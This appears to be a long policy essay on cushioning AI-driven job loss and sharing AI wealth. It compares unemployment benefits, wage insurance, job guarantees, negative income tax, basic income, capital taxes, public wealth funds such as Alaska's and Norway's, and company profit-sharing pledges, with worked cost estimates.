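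Whole regions can fail to recover. Imports from China rose quickly in the 2000s and levelled off around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment in the hardest-hit parts of the United States was still depressed in 2019. Few people had moved away to find work. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) found that politics in these places also became more extreme. Majority-white districts became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and majority-minority districts became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

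AI could displace workers faster than trade did, particularly in a recession. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research showing that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. Companies that can already replace some of their staff may wait until falling sales force them to cut costs, and then many make the cuts at the same time.

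### Unemployment benefit

Unemployment benefit is the quickest protection to expand because it already exists. In most US states it replaces roughly half of a worker's previous wage, up to a ceiling, for as long as 26 weeks. The ceiling matters because many of the jobs at risk from AI are well paid. If a state pays at most $600 a week, someone who earned $1,000 a week gets half their wage, but someone who earned $2,500 gets only 24%.

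Many people who are out of work cannot get unemployment insurance. The self-employed usually do not qualify, and neither do graduates who have never had a job, so the benefit does not help new graduates if companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners. *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* (Monroe, 2026) urges policymakers to prepare for AI by investing in programmes that make people more financially resilient.

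The US had to expand unemployment benefits in a hurry during the pandemic, and its administrative systems were not ready. In March 2020 Congress wanted to replace lost wages in full, but many states' computers could not calculate a different supplement for each person, so every recipient got an extra $600 a week. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) calculated that 76% of eligible workers could then receive more than they had earned. Congress also created a temporary benefit for the self-employed, with few checks at first. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in all the pandemic unemployment programmes cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. States could have prevented much of that waste by building better records and software years earlier.

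Generous unemployment benefits do discourage people from looking for work, which is the usual objection to them, but the effect is fairly small. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012) compared German workers just above and below the ages at which they qualified for longer benefits, and found that each extra month of benefits kept people out of work only a few days longer.

In the United States, people who lose their jobs can also lose their health insurance. The economist Edwards (2026) considers this the main obstacle to any long-term programme for the unemployed, because people who keep their former employer's plan must pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. Longer cash benefits would help much less if most of the money went on premiums, so a plan for AI unemployment should include health cover that does not depend on an employer.

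*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions administer unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also bring them into contact with workers they could organise. Unions already run unemployment funds in Denmark, Sweden and Finland. In the United States, fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, so unions there would have to start with few members.

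### Retraining

Politicians often prefer retraining to cash, but the evidence for it is mixed. Third Way, a centrist US think tank, puts retraining first in its plan for AI disruption and calls skills the most powerful defence against new technology. Brookings, however, notes that training does not itself create good jobs, and that much of the American system follows what a former labour secretary called "train and pray", meaning that workers are trained in the hope that they will find jobs.

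Some programmes do work. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lose their jobs to imports. Some officials judged applications more strictly than others, so similar workers were accepted or rejected partly by luck. Accepted workers, who could train while drawing benefits, earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those rejected, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

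Programmes that train people for particular industries, with employers' help, do better still. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* and found that participants earned between 14% and 39% more in the year after training. But these programmes choose applicants carefully, and each prepares people for a limited number of vacancies, so a government could not expect the same results if millions of people needed new careers in the same year.

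Faster AI progress also reduces the value of new skills, because they may not stay useful for long. Suppose a year-long course costs $10,000 plus $40,000 in lost wages, and then raises a worker's pay by $12,500 a year. It pays for itself after four years. If AI takes over the new job after two, the worker or the government has lost $25,000. Short courses for jobs with a current shortage of workers are therefore a safer investment than long ones. Brookings recommends skilled nursing and the building trades, which are harder to automate than office work, though it does not assume they will stay that way.

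### Wage insurance and transition insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A scheme that covers half the gap would pay $8,000 a year to someone who used to earn $60,000 and now earns $44,000. Unlike unemployment benefit, wage insurance pays people only once they are working, so they have a reason to accept a job soon.

The best evidence on wage insurance comes from a programme within Trade Adjustment Assistance. The programme covered half the gap between workers' old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if they were at least 50 and their new job paid less than $50,000 a year. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, who were otherwise very similar. Eligible workers were between 8 and 17 percentage points more likely to have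 a job over the next two years, and they earned roughly $18,000 more over four years. The programme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

A Canadian trial in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, had less encouraging results. It randomly offered some displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within six months. The offer raised the share who did so by only about four percentage points, and the effect soon faded. Wage insurance may therefore help some groups much more than others. Neither study shows what would happen if millions of people received wage insurance at once and competed for the same jobs.

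In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan offers a costed scheme to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. In 2001, he and Lori Kletzer had already proposed wage insurance and a temporary health insurance subsidy for displaced workers.

Whether this kind of insurance stays affordable depends on how many people need it and for how long. If 2% of 160 million workers lose their jobs each year and each draws $30,000 a year for six months, the scheme costs $48 billion, or $300 per worker. If 10% lose their jobs and draw the same benefit for 18 months, it costs $720 billion, or $4,500 per worker. These figures are illustrative and are not Litan's. Fire insurers can likewise charge low premiums only because most houses do not catch fire in the same year.

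Insurers also need to decide whose losses count. Trade Adjustment Assistance required evidence that people had lost their jobs because of imports. Proving that AI was responsible would be harder, since companies also cut staff because of interest rates, tariffs or bad management. Covering every displaced worker, whatever the cause, would be simpler and quicker. Drawing on lessons from past trade programmes, Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* recommends that aid match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and leave workers free to choose how to use it.

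Under Germany's short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, companies cut employees' hours instead of dismissing people, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. The scheme helped keep German unemployment low during the 2008 financial crisis. It works best when the drop in demand is temporary. If AI has permanently taken over a job, the subsidy only delays the dismissal, although the delay gives the worker time to train or look for other work.

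### Guaranteed jobs

A job guarantee offers public work to anyone who cannot find a private job. Edwards suggests letting people choose such work instead of unemployment benefit, starting with an expansion of AmeriCorps, the US national service programme.

Austria tried a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna, starting in October 2020. Any resident unemployed for more than a year could take a job at regular wages, but nobody had to. Kasy and Lehner (2022) randomly divided 62 people into one group that started at once and another that started a few months later, and also compared the town with similar ones. *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* reports that participants had more income and security, more social contact and a stronger sense of being valued, but their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town almost disappeared.

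The trial was tiny, and its organisers could find or create a suitable job for each person. With millions of participants, a government would need to plan useful work, hire supervisors and buy equipment. It could start with tasks that already lack workers, such as care for the elderly. If AI and robots could do that work better and more cheaply, the government would have to accept that it was employing people partly to give them the benefits of having a job.

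### Negative income tax and basic income

A negative income tax gives money to people with low incomes and reduces the payment gradually as they earn more:

payment = guarantee − (reduction rate × earnings)

With a guarantee of $30,000 and a reduction rate of 50%, someone who earns nothing receives $30,000. Someone who earns $20,000 receives another $20,000, for a total of $40,000. Payments stop once earnings reach $60,000. A lower reduction rate gives people more reason to work but costs more, because payments also go to people with higher earnings. At a rate of 30%, payments would stop at $100,000.

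The United States tested this idea in four experiments between 1968 and 1982, offering randomly chosen families different guarantees and reduction rates. Robins (1985) compared the results and found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three. These reductions disappointed supporters, though most people kept working.

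A basic income goes to everybody, with no reduction for earnings. The non-profit OpenResearch ran the largest recent US trial of regular cash payments, with early funding from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Of 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, 1,000 chosen at random received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and the others received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour force by two percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' other income fell by about $1,500 a year, compared with $12,000 in payments. Recipients did not find better jobs. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains then faded.

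The trial shows that people mostly keep working when they get extra cash, but it provides little evidence about people who cannot find work. Participants could look for jobs in a normal economy, and so few people got the money that it could hardly affect local wages or prices. The $12,000 a year would also not replace an office worker's salary. On the other hand, the fall in working time would matter less in an economy where AI did most of the work.

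A universal payment costs far more than a negative income tax, which pays people less as their income rises. Paying $30,000 to each of about 265 million American adults would cost about $8 trillion a year, more than the federal budget. The government could recover much of this through higher taxes on people who still earn well, but it would first have to pass those taxes. A negative income tax therefore has a clear advantage during the transition. Its main weakness is that tax offices usually learn people's incomes only after the year ends, so they would need monthly data to pay people soon after they lose their jobs.

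### What it would cost

The table shows the cost of paying $30,000 a year to each displaced worker in a workforce of 160 million. It assumes that these workers have no other earnings and that each had paid an average amount of payroll tax, which finances US pensions and health care for the elderly.

| Share of workers displaced | People | Yearly benefits | Benefits as a share of GDP | Lost payroll tax | Total cost per remaining worker |
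|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2 million | $96 billion | 0.3% | $35 billion | $840 |
| 10% | 16 million | $480 billion | 1.5% | $175 billion | $4,500 |
| 30% | 48 million | $1.44 trillion | 4.6% | $525 billion | $17,500 |

The table assumes a workforce of 160 million, which is slightly low. At the end of 2025, the US labour force was about 171 million, of whom about 164 million had jobs, so benefits would cost roughly 2% more than the table shows. The other figures are based on a gross domestic product (GDP) of about $31 trillion and payroll tax revenue of about $1.75 trillion a year.

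The cost per remaining worker rises faster than the number of displaced people, because fewer workers are left to share it. If *d* is the share displaced, this cost is proportional to *d* / (1 − *d*). When displacement rises from 10% to 30%, the total cost triples but the cost per remaining worker almost quadruples. Income tax revenue would fall too, and if AI mainly displaced well-paid people, the losses would be larger than the table shows.

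A country could afford even the $1.44 trillion in the last row if AI made it much richer. After one year of 15% growth, that would be about 4% of GDP. But the extra income might go mainly to the owners of AI companies. A government that relied on payroll tax would then collect little of it, and would need to tax capital or own a share of capital through a public wealth fund.

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that societies already know how to deal with AI unemployment. Most Americans have no job, because they are children, pensioners, carers or students, and welfare programmes support many of them. More productive technology makes those programmes easier to pay for. This is a good argument against the idea that AI needs an entirely new welfare system, but it does not solve the problem of speed. Pensions and child benefits grew over decades, and an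 accountant who loses their job to AI has to pay the mortgage next month.

### When there is no next job

Retraining, wage insurance and short-term benefits are designed for workers who will eventually find another job. US employers had roughly seven million vacancies at the end of 2025. If 2% of workers lost their jobs within a year, 3.2 million more people would be looking for work, and most could expect to find it. If 10% did, 16 million more would be looking, over twice the number of vacancies. Employers could easily absorb the same 16 million over ten years, since they hire more than five million people in a typical month.

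When vacancies are scarce, helping one jobseeker find work can leave another without it. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in France that offered job-search help to young graduates in 235 areas and varied the share of jobseekers who received the offer. Those who got help found stable work sooner, but partly by taking jobs that those without help would otherwise have got, especially where jobs were hard to find.

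Governments can identify the limit by tracking how many people are still looking for work when their benefits end. If jobseekers have a 24% chance of finding work each month, about 19% of them are still looking after six months. If the chance falls to 11%, about half are. At that point a six-month benefit no longer covers a typical search for work, and the government should switch to income support without an end date.

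A severe recession can look like job loss from AI for a while. In mid-2010 the typical unemployed American had been looking for work for almost six months, and most eventually found it. But in a recession, production falls along with employment. If production keeps growing while vacancies disappear, employers probably no longer need the workers. A government could use these two signs together to trigger protections for workers.

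Some measures could fail even while there are still job vacancies. If AI can do a job for $5 an hour, no employer will pay a person much more than that to do it. Wage insurance would then have to make up most of a worker's income, and a scheme that pays at most $10,000 over two years could not do that.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also matches measures to the severity of the disruption. At 5% unemployment, it proposes training grants, wage insurance and rewards for companies that retain and redeploy their workers. At 10%, it prioritises larger unemployment benefits, with extra help for particular industries and for basic needs. If AI can replace human labour in general, Anthropic says governments will also have to consider how fast companies introduce it. The unemployment rate alone is a poor way to decide between these stages, because it excludes people who have given up looking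 for work and could fall while the number of people without jobs kept rising.

### Status and purpose

Replacing all lost wages would still leave many people worse off. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied unemployment in Marienthal, the Austrian factory settlement where the job guarantee trial later took place. After its textile mill closed in 1929, almost everyone was out of work. People had more free time but did less with it. They borrowed fewer library books, even though the library had stopped charging, and took less part in clubs and politics. Jahoda later argued that, besides providing pay, a job structures the day, brings people into contact with others, involves them in shared goals and gives them status.

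*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews studies of the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and people whose spouses support them. Whether these people are content without paid work depends partly on whether they chose to stop, whether they have other sources of the benefits that work provides, and how their society treats people without jobs.

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their days and incomes hardly changed. What changed was their status, because they were no longer expected to have a job. Governments could therefore offer voluntary early retirement before companies make people redundant. They could also make payments a right for everyone on a low income, so that people do not have to prove that they have failed to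 find work.

Shorter working weeks would let more people keep some of the benefits of a job. If AI reduced the work people need to do by 10%, cutting a 40-hour week to 36 hours would in principle keep everyone employed. Weekly pay would also fall by 10% unless employers raised hourly wages. In practice, the remaining work is hard to share evenly. AI may replace nearly all translators but hardly any plumbers, and translators cannot take over some of the plumbers' hours.

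### Choosing between the measures

Two recent attempts to organise these policies use very different methods. Brookings interviewed experts and held a national workshop with union leaders, regulators, technology companies, investors and academics. Its report sorts policies into four groups by what they are meant to do:

- **Brakes** slow the automation of jobs. Illinois, for example, has banned the use of AI in place of mental health professionals.
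- **Steers** influence what workers and employers choose, such as incentives for young people to train as nurses.
- **Buffers** reduce the harm to people who lose work, as unemployment benefit and wage insurance do.
- **Shifts** change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter week or shared ownership of the wealth that AI creates.

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by how much agency they give people, how well they protect welfare, how feasible they are and how well they would work in different scenarios. A longer Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated process with several AI agents to assess 24 policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends phasing in measures, with a negative income tax at the centre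 and industrial policy in support.

The Brookings groups help a government notice what it has neglected, but they do not show which policies work best. A government can use DeepMind's criteria to choose between policies, but the result depends on how much weight it gives each criterion. Suppose retraining scores 8 for feasibility and 2 for durability, while a negative income tax scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, the tax scores higher, by 6 to 5. If feasibility counts for 70%, retraining scores higher, by 6.2 to 5.2. AI agents can easily assess many combinations, but agents that learned from the same economic literature will probably share its mistakes, so their scores can't replace trials.

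Public support also affects which measures survive a change of government. CSAIP, a US group that develops economic policies for AI, surveyed 56,000 Americans on 79 proposals. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 proposals had more supporters than opponents, and that support for the top twelve exceeded opposition by at least 40 percentage points. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support, compared with 30 of the 31 that did not mention it, so familiar policies may be easier to pass than ones designed specifically for AI.

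Policies on jobs and training were more popular than those on income support, taxes or ownership. A Milken-Harris poll described by Fortune (2026) similarly found that workers want help with the transition, including wage insurance, more than "a check to sit it out". Opinions may change if jobs become scarce. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that machines did almost all paid work, they favoured sharing the gains broadly and equally.

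CSAIP warns that popular policies are not necessarily effective, and one-sentence arguments test public support less severely than a real campaign would. Its results also give governments an awkward choice, because the most popular measures depend most on workers finding another job. A government could begin with what voters already support, such as wage insurance and better unemployment benefits, and deliver both through a system that holds current income records for every adult. If jobs stopped coming back, it could use the same system to pay a negative income tax within weeks.

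## Sharing the wealth when income shifts from labour to capital

As AI replaces workers, the money that firms used to pay in wages goes to the owners of capital, such as AI systems, data centres and the firms that use them. People without wages will then need either some capital of their own or support from a government that can tax other people's capital.

### Why capital's share could rise

About 60% of US income goes to labour and 40% to capital. How that split changes as machines accumulate depends on how easily firms can use machines in place of workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model:

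capital's share / labour's share = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant. As capital per worker grows, labour's share rises if σ is below 1, because machines still need people to run them and people become scarcer relative to machines. Capital's share rises if σ is above 1, because firms replace people with the extra machines. A tenfold rise in capital per worker would cut capital's share from 40% to 6% if σ is 0.5, leave it at 40% if σ is 1, and raise it to 68% if σ is 2.

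Economists disagree even about past values of σ. Chirinko (2008) reviewed the evidence and favoured values between 0.4 and 0.6, while Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) estimated about 1.25. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) accept the lower values for the past but expect advanced AI to push σ above 1, because AI could do the work that machines still need people for. They conclude that full automation would probably make inequality grow indefinitely, and they see no obvious solution.

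Inequality would grow because capital is distributed much more unequally than wages. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty (2014) found that the best-paid tenth of workers typically get 25% to 30% of all wages, while the richest tenth of the population own more than half of all wealth and the poorer half usually own less than 5%. Owners can also reinvest their returns year after year, while workers' hours are limited. Bostrom and colleagues add that capital may be easier to pass on to children than talent or skills.

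Suppose the poorer half gets 30% of wages and 5% of capital income. With today's split between wages and capital income, they get 20% of all income. If capital's share rose to 80%, theirs would fall to 10%, and the economy would have to double in size for them to keep the income they have now.

### Whether human work stays scarce

Labour would keep a larger share of income if customers kept paying for human work. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses a "relational sector" as one thing that might stay scarce. This sector consists of work that customers value partly because a person does it, such as teaching, nursing or live music.

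Cheap goods could even increase labour's share. A household might spend $20 of every $100 on services from people and $80 on goods. If AI cuts the price of goods by 90% and the household buys the same things, the goods cost $8 and the services make up 71% of its spending. But if the household uses the savings to buy ten times as many goods, the services stay at 20%. The outcome depends on whether people eventually have enough of what AI makes.

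Restrepo (2025) is more pessimistic in *We Won't Be Missed*. In his model, computers can do all the work that growth depends on, so no worker can earn more than the cost of running computers that could do the same job. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as the economy grows, though wages need not collapse.

Nobody has observed an economy like this, so the dispute probably won't be settled before governments have to prepare. They don't need to settle it, because even a fall in labour's share of income to 30% would undermine a tax system built on wages. The relational sector would also have to absorb many people at once. If millions of former office workers became carers and tutors, competition for jobs would push down pay.

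### Taxing capital and AI

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe how the main taxes could lose their usefulness one after another. Labour taxes would first raise less as wages shrink, so governments would rely instead on taxing what people buy. Later, AI systems would use a growing share of output themselves, for example to build more data centres. Human consumption would then be too small a part of the economy to fund government, which would leave taxes on capital.

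Tax rates would not have to be extreme at first. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 20%. With today's split of 60% labour and 40% capital, it collects 26% of national income. If labour's share fell to 20%, it would collect 22%, and raising the capital tax to 25% would close the gap. To replace half of the lost wages as well, the government would need a capital tax of 50%.

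Amodei, of Anthropic, suggests paying for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. A weakness of the capital gains tax is that investors usually owe it only when they sell. A founder whose shares rise a hundredfold can borrow against them and owe no tax on the gain for decades.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. A government could collect it from customers in its own country even if the data centre is abroad. The revenue would be small for now. At OpenAI's capacity of about 10 trillion tokens a day, a tax of $1 per million tokens would raise less than $4 billion a year. Supporting a tenth of American workers would cost $480 billion, and raising that from OpenAI alone would require a tax of about $130 per million tokens, far more than most models cost to use. The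 tax would also miss companies that replace staff with their own models, because there would be no sale to tax.

Owners can move capital out of a government's reach. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman) estimated that multinational companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they exempted American companies from its main rules. Data centres are hard to move, but a company can build its next one in another country, and it can quickly transfer the legal ownership of a model.

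### Who would own the capital

Governments could also give people a share of the capital itself. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens. A basic income gives the least, because citizens influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate those companies. Free public services are similar, except that the state also decides what people receive. With a public wealth fund, the state is a shareholder and gets dividends even from companies that move abroad. With universal basic capital, people own shares themselves and receive dividends directly from the companies.

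In 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power that runs advanced AI, which they could use, sell or donate.

| Design | Who owns the capital | Who decides | When to set it up | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and payments | Private investors | The legislature | Payment system early, rates later | A budget vote |
| Public wealth fund | The state | Fund managers under political rules | Before AI shares rise sharply | Politicians spend the fund or stop its dividends |
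| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Shareholders | Earliest, since every citizen needs an account and a stake | Citizens sell, or the state taxes or seizes the shares |
| Shares of computing power | Data-centre operators | Each citizen, within the operator's terms | Before operators sell their capacity to others | The operator cuts off access |

A share of computing power would be worth little today. If OpenAI divided its 10 trillion daily tokens among everyone on Earth, each person would get about 1,200, roughly enough for a page or two of text. If it divided them among Americans alone, each would get about 29,000, or 6% of what a model uses to do a researcher's daily work. A right to a fixed quantity would also lose value as computing got cheaper, so people would need a fixed percentage of the total.

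Universal basic capital has a similar problem of scale. At a return of 4%, a person needs $750,000 of capital to receive $30,000 a year. For 265 million American adults, that is about $199 trillion, more than the entire net worth of American households. The US government has made a tiny start by putting $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If that grows by 7% a year, it will be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18, enough to pay about $135 a year at a 4% return.

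A government can acquire capital by taxing companies in shares. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, which would be distributed to all adults. If a fund kept those shares instead, it would own 22% of each company after ten years. Existing investors' stakes would shrink by the same proportion, which would give companies a reason to move abroad before the tax began. Moving would no longer help once the fund held the shares.

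People could buy shares with a basic income, so it isn't obvious why a state should hand out capital. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons. People might otherwise save too little or invest badly. Wide ownership might protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from the political power of a few very rich owners. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals and vote its shares as a block.

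Anthropic lists basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity as options if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, but is unsure which is right. Governments should not wait for an answer, because some options are much harder to delay than others. They can raise taxes after the gains appear, but by then a stake in AI companies could cost many times more.

### What Alaska and Norway show

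Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of their state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. It now holds more than $80 billion, or about $110,000 for each resident, and the state has paid nearly everyone a yearly dividend since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2018) found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

Alaska's constitution prevents politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't protect the dividend. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, cutting it from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve the dividend annually, like other spending. Alaska has no income tax, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for state money. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,000 in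 2025, when it was less than 1% of each resident's share of the fund.

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The fund is worth more than $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian, and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It pays no dividends to citizens. Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3% of it a year, roughly $11,000 per person, mostly on public services that taxes also fund. The 3% limit is a guideline rather than a law, but governments have followed it more consistently than Alaska has followed its dividend formula.

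Both funds drew on oil deposits that governments controlled and nobody could move abroad, and Norway still taxes oil profits at 78%. An AI fund would lack these advantages. Private companies own the leading AI systems, so a government that wanted a share of the wealth would have to tax the companies, buy stakes in them, or demand stakes in return for something they need, such as land, electricity or public contracts. Norway also took three decades to build its fund, while an intelligence explosion might leave only a few years to build one.

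Other funds have done much worse. Nauru, a Pacific island state, saved its phosphate mining income in a trust that was worth more than A$1 billion in the early 1990s. It lost most of that within about a decade through bad investments and heavy borrowing. According to US prosecutors, officials and their associates embezzled $4.5 billion from Malaysia's 1MDB fund. Norway makes theft harder by publishing every holding, and it limits favouritism by investing only abroad.

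An AI fund in a country with leading AI companies would create a further conflict of interest. If the state budget depended on AI dividends, the government would lose revenue whenever regulators slowed AI development. The regulator should therefore be independent of the ministry that spends the dividends, and the fund should own shares in many industries.

### What companies have promised

AI companies could also promise in advance to share their gains. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a binding contract under which a company would give away part of any enormous profits. In their example, which works like income tax bands, a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

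Signing such a contract would cost a company little now, since no company has ever made a profit of 1% of world output, about $1.25 trillion. A company with twice that profit would owe about $261 billion a year, which is more than all official foreign aid but only about $31 for each person on Earth. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a contract.

OpenAI made a stronger promise when it began taking investors' money in 2019. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above investors' caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. As OpenAI's need for money grew, investors wanted ordinary shares. In October 2025 the company abolished the caps and gave the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation can acquire more shares if their price rises more than tenfold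 over 15 years.

That exchange leaves the non-profit better off if OpenAI has ordinary success but worse off if it has extraordinary success, which is the case the caps were meant for. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company were worth $500 billion, the non-profit would have got nothing under the caps but would get $130 billion from its stake. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would have got $9 trillion under the caps but would get only $2.6 trillion from its stake, before any extra shares.

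Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They can choose who benefits, and a government cannot plan a welfare system around gifts it has no power to require. OpenAI's caps on investors' returns were part of its legal structure, but even they lasted only six years and ended before any investor had reached one.

### Why everyone alive has a claim

Bostrom and colleagues argue that the benefits of superintelligence should reach people who have no connection with AI. It could endanger everyone, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it. She has not agreed to the risk and cannot avoid it, so fairness requires that she get a reasonable share of the benefits if things go well.

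Under the Risk Compensation Principle, when one party's activity exposes others to danger, policymakers should consider compensating those people for the risk itself, whether or not the harm happens. The principle matters most where nobody could pay full compensation afterwards, for example because the victims would be dead.

Compensating everyone in advance for the risk of being killed by superintelligence would be impossible. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which implies paying each person $130,000 for a 1% risk of death. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to more than eight years of world output. Poorer countries use much lower values, but even a tenth of this sum would be most of a year's output. The compensation would have to come out of the gains from superintelligence, which is a reason to commit to it before those gains arrive.

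One objection to the principle is that people will benefit anyway, through cheaper goods and new medicines. Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits they spread, could discourage useful experiments. But a new medicine doesn't compensate people who can't afford it. The principle also covers only who should share in a success, so a company can't use it to justify a reckless project by promising to pay the survivors.

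### What $40,000 for everyone would take

Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give every person $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the payments would have cost $304 trillion a year, which is 5% of about $6.1 quadrillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, so it would have had to grow to about 50 to 75 times its size.

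In 2026, world output is roughly $125 trillion at market rates, or $220 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. Paying $40,000 to each of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would cost $332 trillion and require output of $6.6 quadrillion, 30 to 53 times today's level. Much of the apparent progress towards that level is due to inflation. It now takes about $53,000 to buy what $40,000 bought in 2017, and paying everyone that much would require output 40 to 70 times today's level.

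The next table shows what 5% of world output would pay each person at lower levels of growth, in today's prices and with today's population.

| World output compared with today | Yearly payment at market rates | Yearly payment adjusted for prices |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $750 | $1,300 |
| 2 times | $1,500 | $2,700 |
| 5 times | $3,800 | $6,600 |
| 10 times | $7,500 | $13,300 |
| 30 times | $22,600 | $39,800 |
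| 53 times | $39,900 | $70,200 |

Even the $1,300 in the first row would make a large difference to the poorest people, because it is close to the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty. A tenfold increase would pay for a modest life in most countries but would not replace an American wage.

At 3% growth a year, output would take about 134 years to reach 53 times its present level. At 15% it would take 28 years, and if output doubled every year, less than six. If a government shared 20% instead of 5%, a thirteenfold increase would be enough for $40,000 each at market rates.

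A payment set at 5% of average output per person would grow only as fast as that average. Recipients could buy plenty of whatever AI made cheap, but richer people would outbid them for things that stay scarce, such as land in popular cities.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a rich enough world, a tiny share of output could satisfy almost everyone's material needs, so whether people get any share at all matters much more than whether it is 1% or 10%. They call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity. But if the world gave only 0.1% of its output, output would have to grow more than 2,600-fold to pay everyone $40,000.

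### Countries without an AI industry

These calculations assume a worldwide tax, which no one has the power to levy. A Filipino worker who loses a call-centre job to an AI model running in Virginia has no vote in American elections, and the Philippine government may be unable to tax the AI company's profits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in July that AI could widen inequality between countries unless they cooperate (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

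The gap between countries could become permanent. RAND models competing blocs of countries that differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. A leading bloc can reinvest its gains in all three. Under some conditions the other blocs never catch up, whatever policies they adopt, but under others the blocs converge, so an early lead matters most where gains feed back quickly into more AI.

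*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes three ways to share the benefits:

- **Resources.** A leading country can share computing power or data. A data centre on the recipient's soil is hard to take back, but the recipient could use it to build dangerous systems or let others do so.
- **Access.** A company can let people in poorer countries use its models cheaply. This can start at once and carries less risk, but the company can end it at any time.
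- **Money.** Governments can transfer part of the profits or growth that AI brings. Recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, but the donors' voters have to approve it every year.

The paper suggests that interested countries could immediately start with low-risk forms of sharing. It adds that powerful states such as the US may share benefits to advance their own economic and security interests. Self-interest can make a promise to share more reliable, but only while the interest lasts. A country that gives others access to its models to win allies might stop once it is strong enough to do without them.

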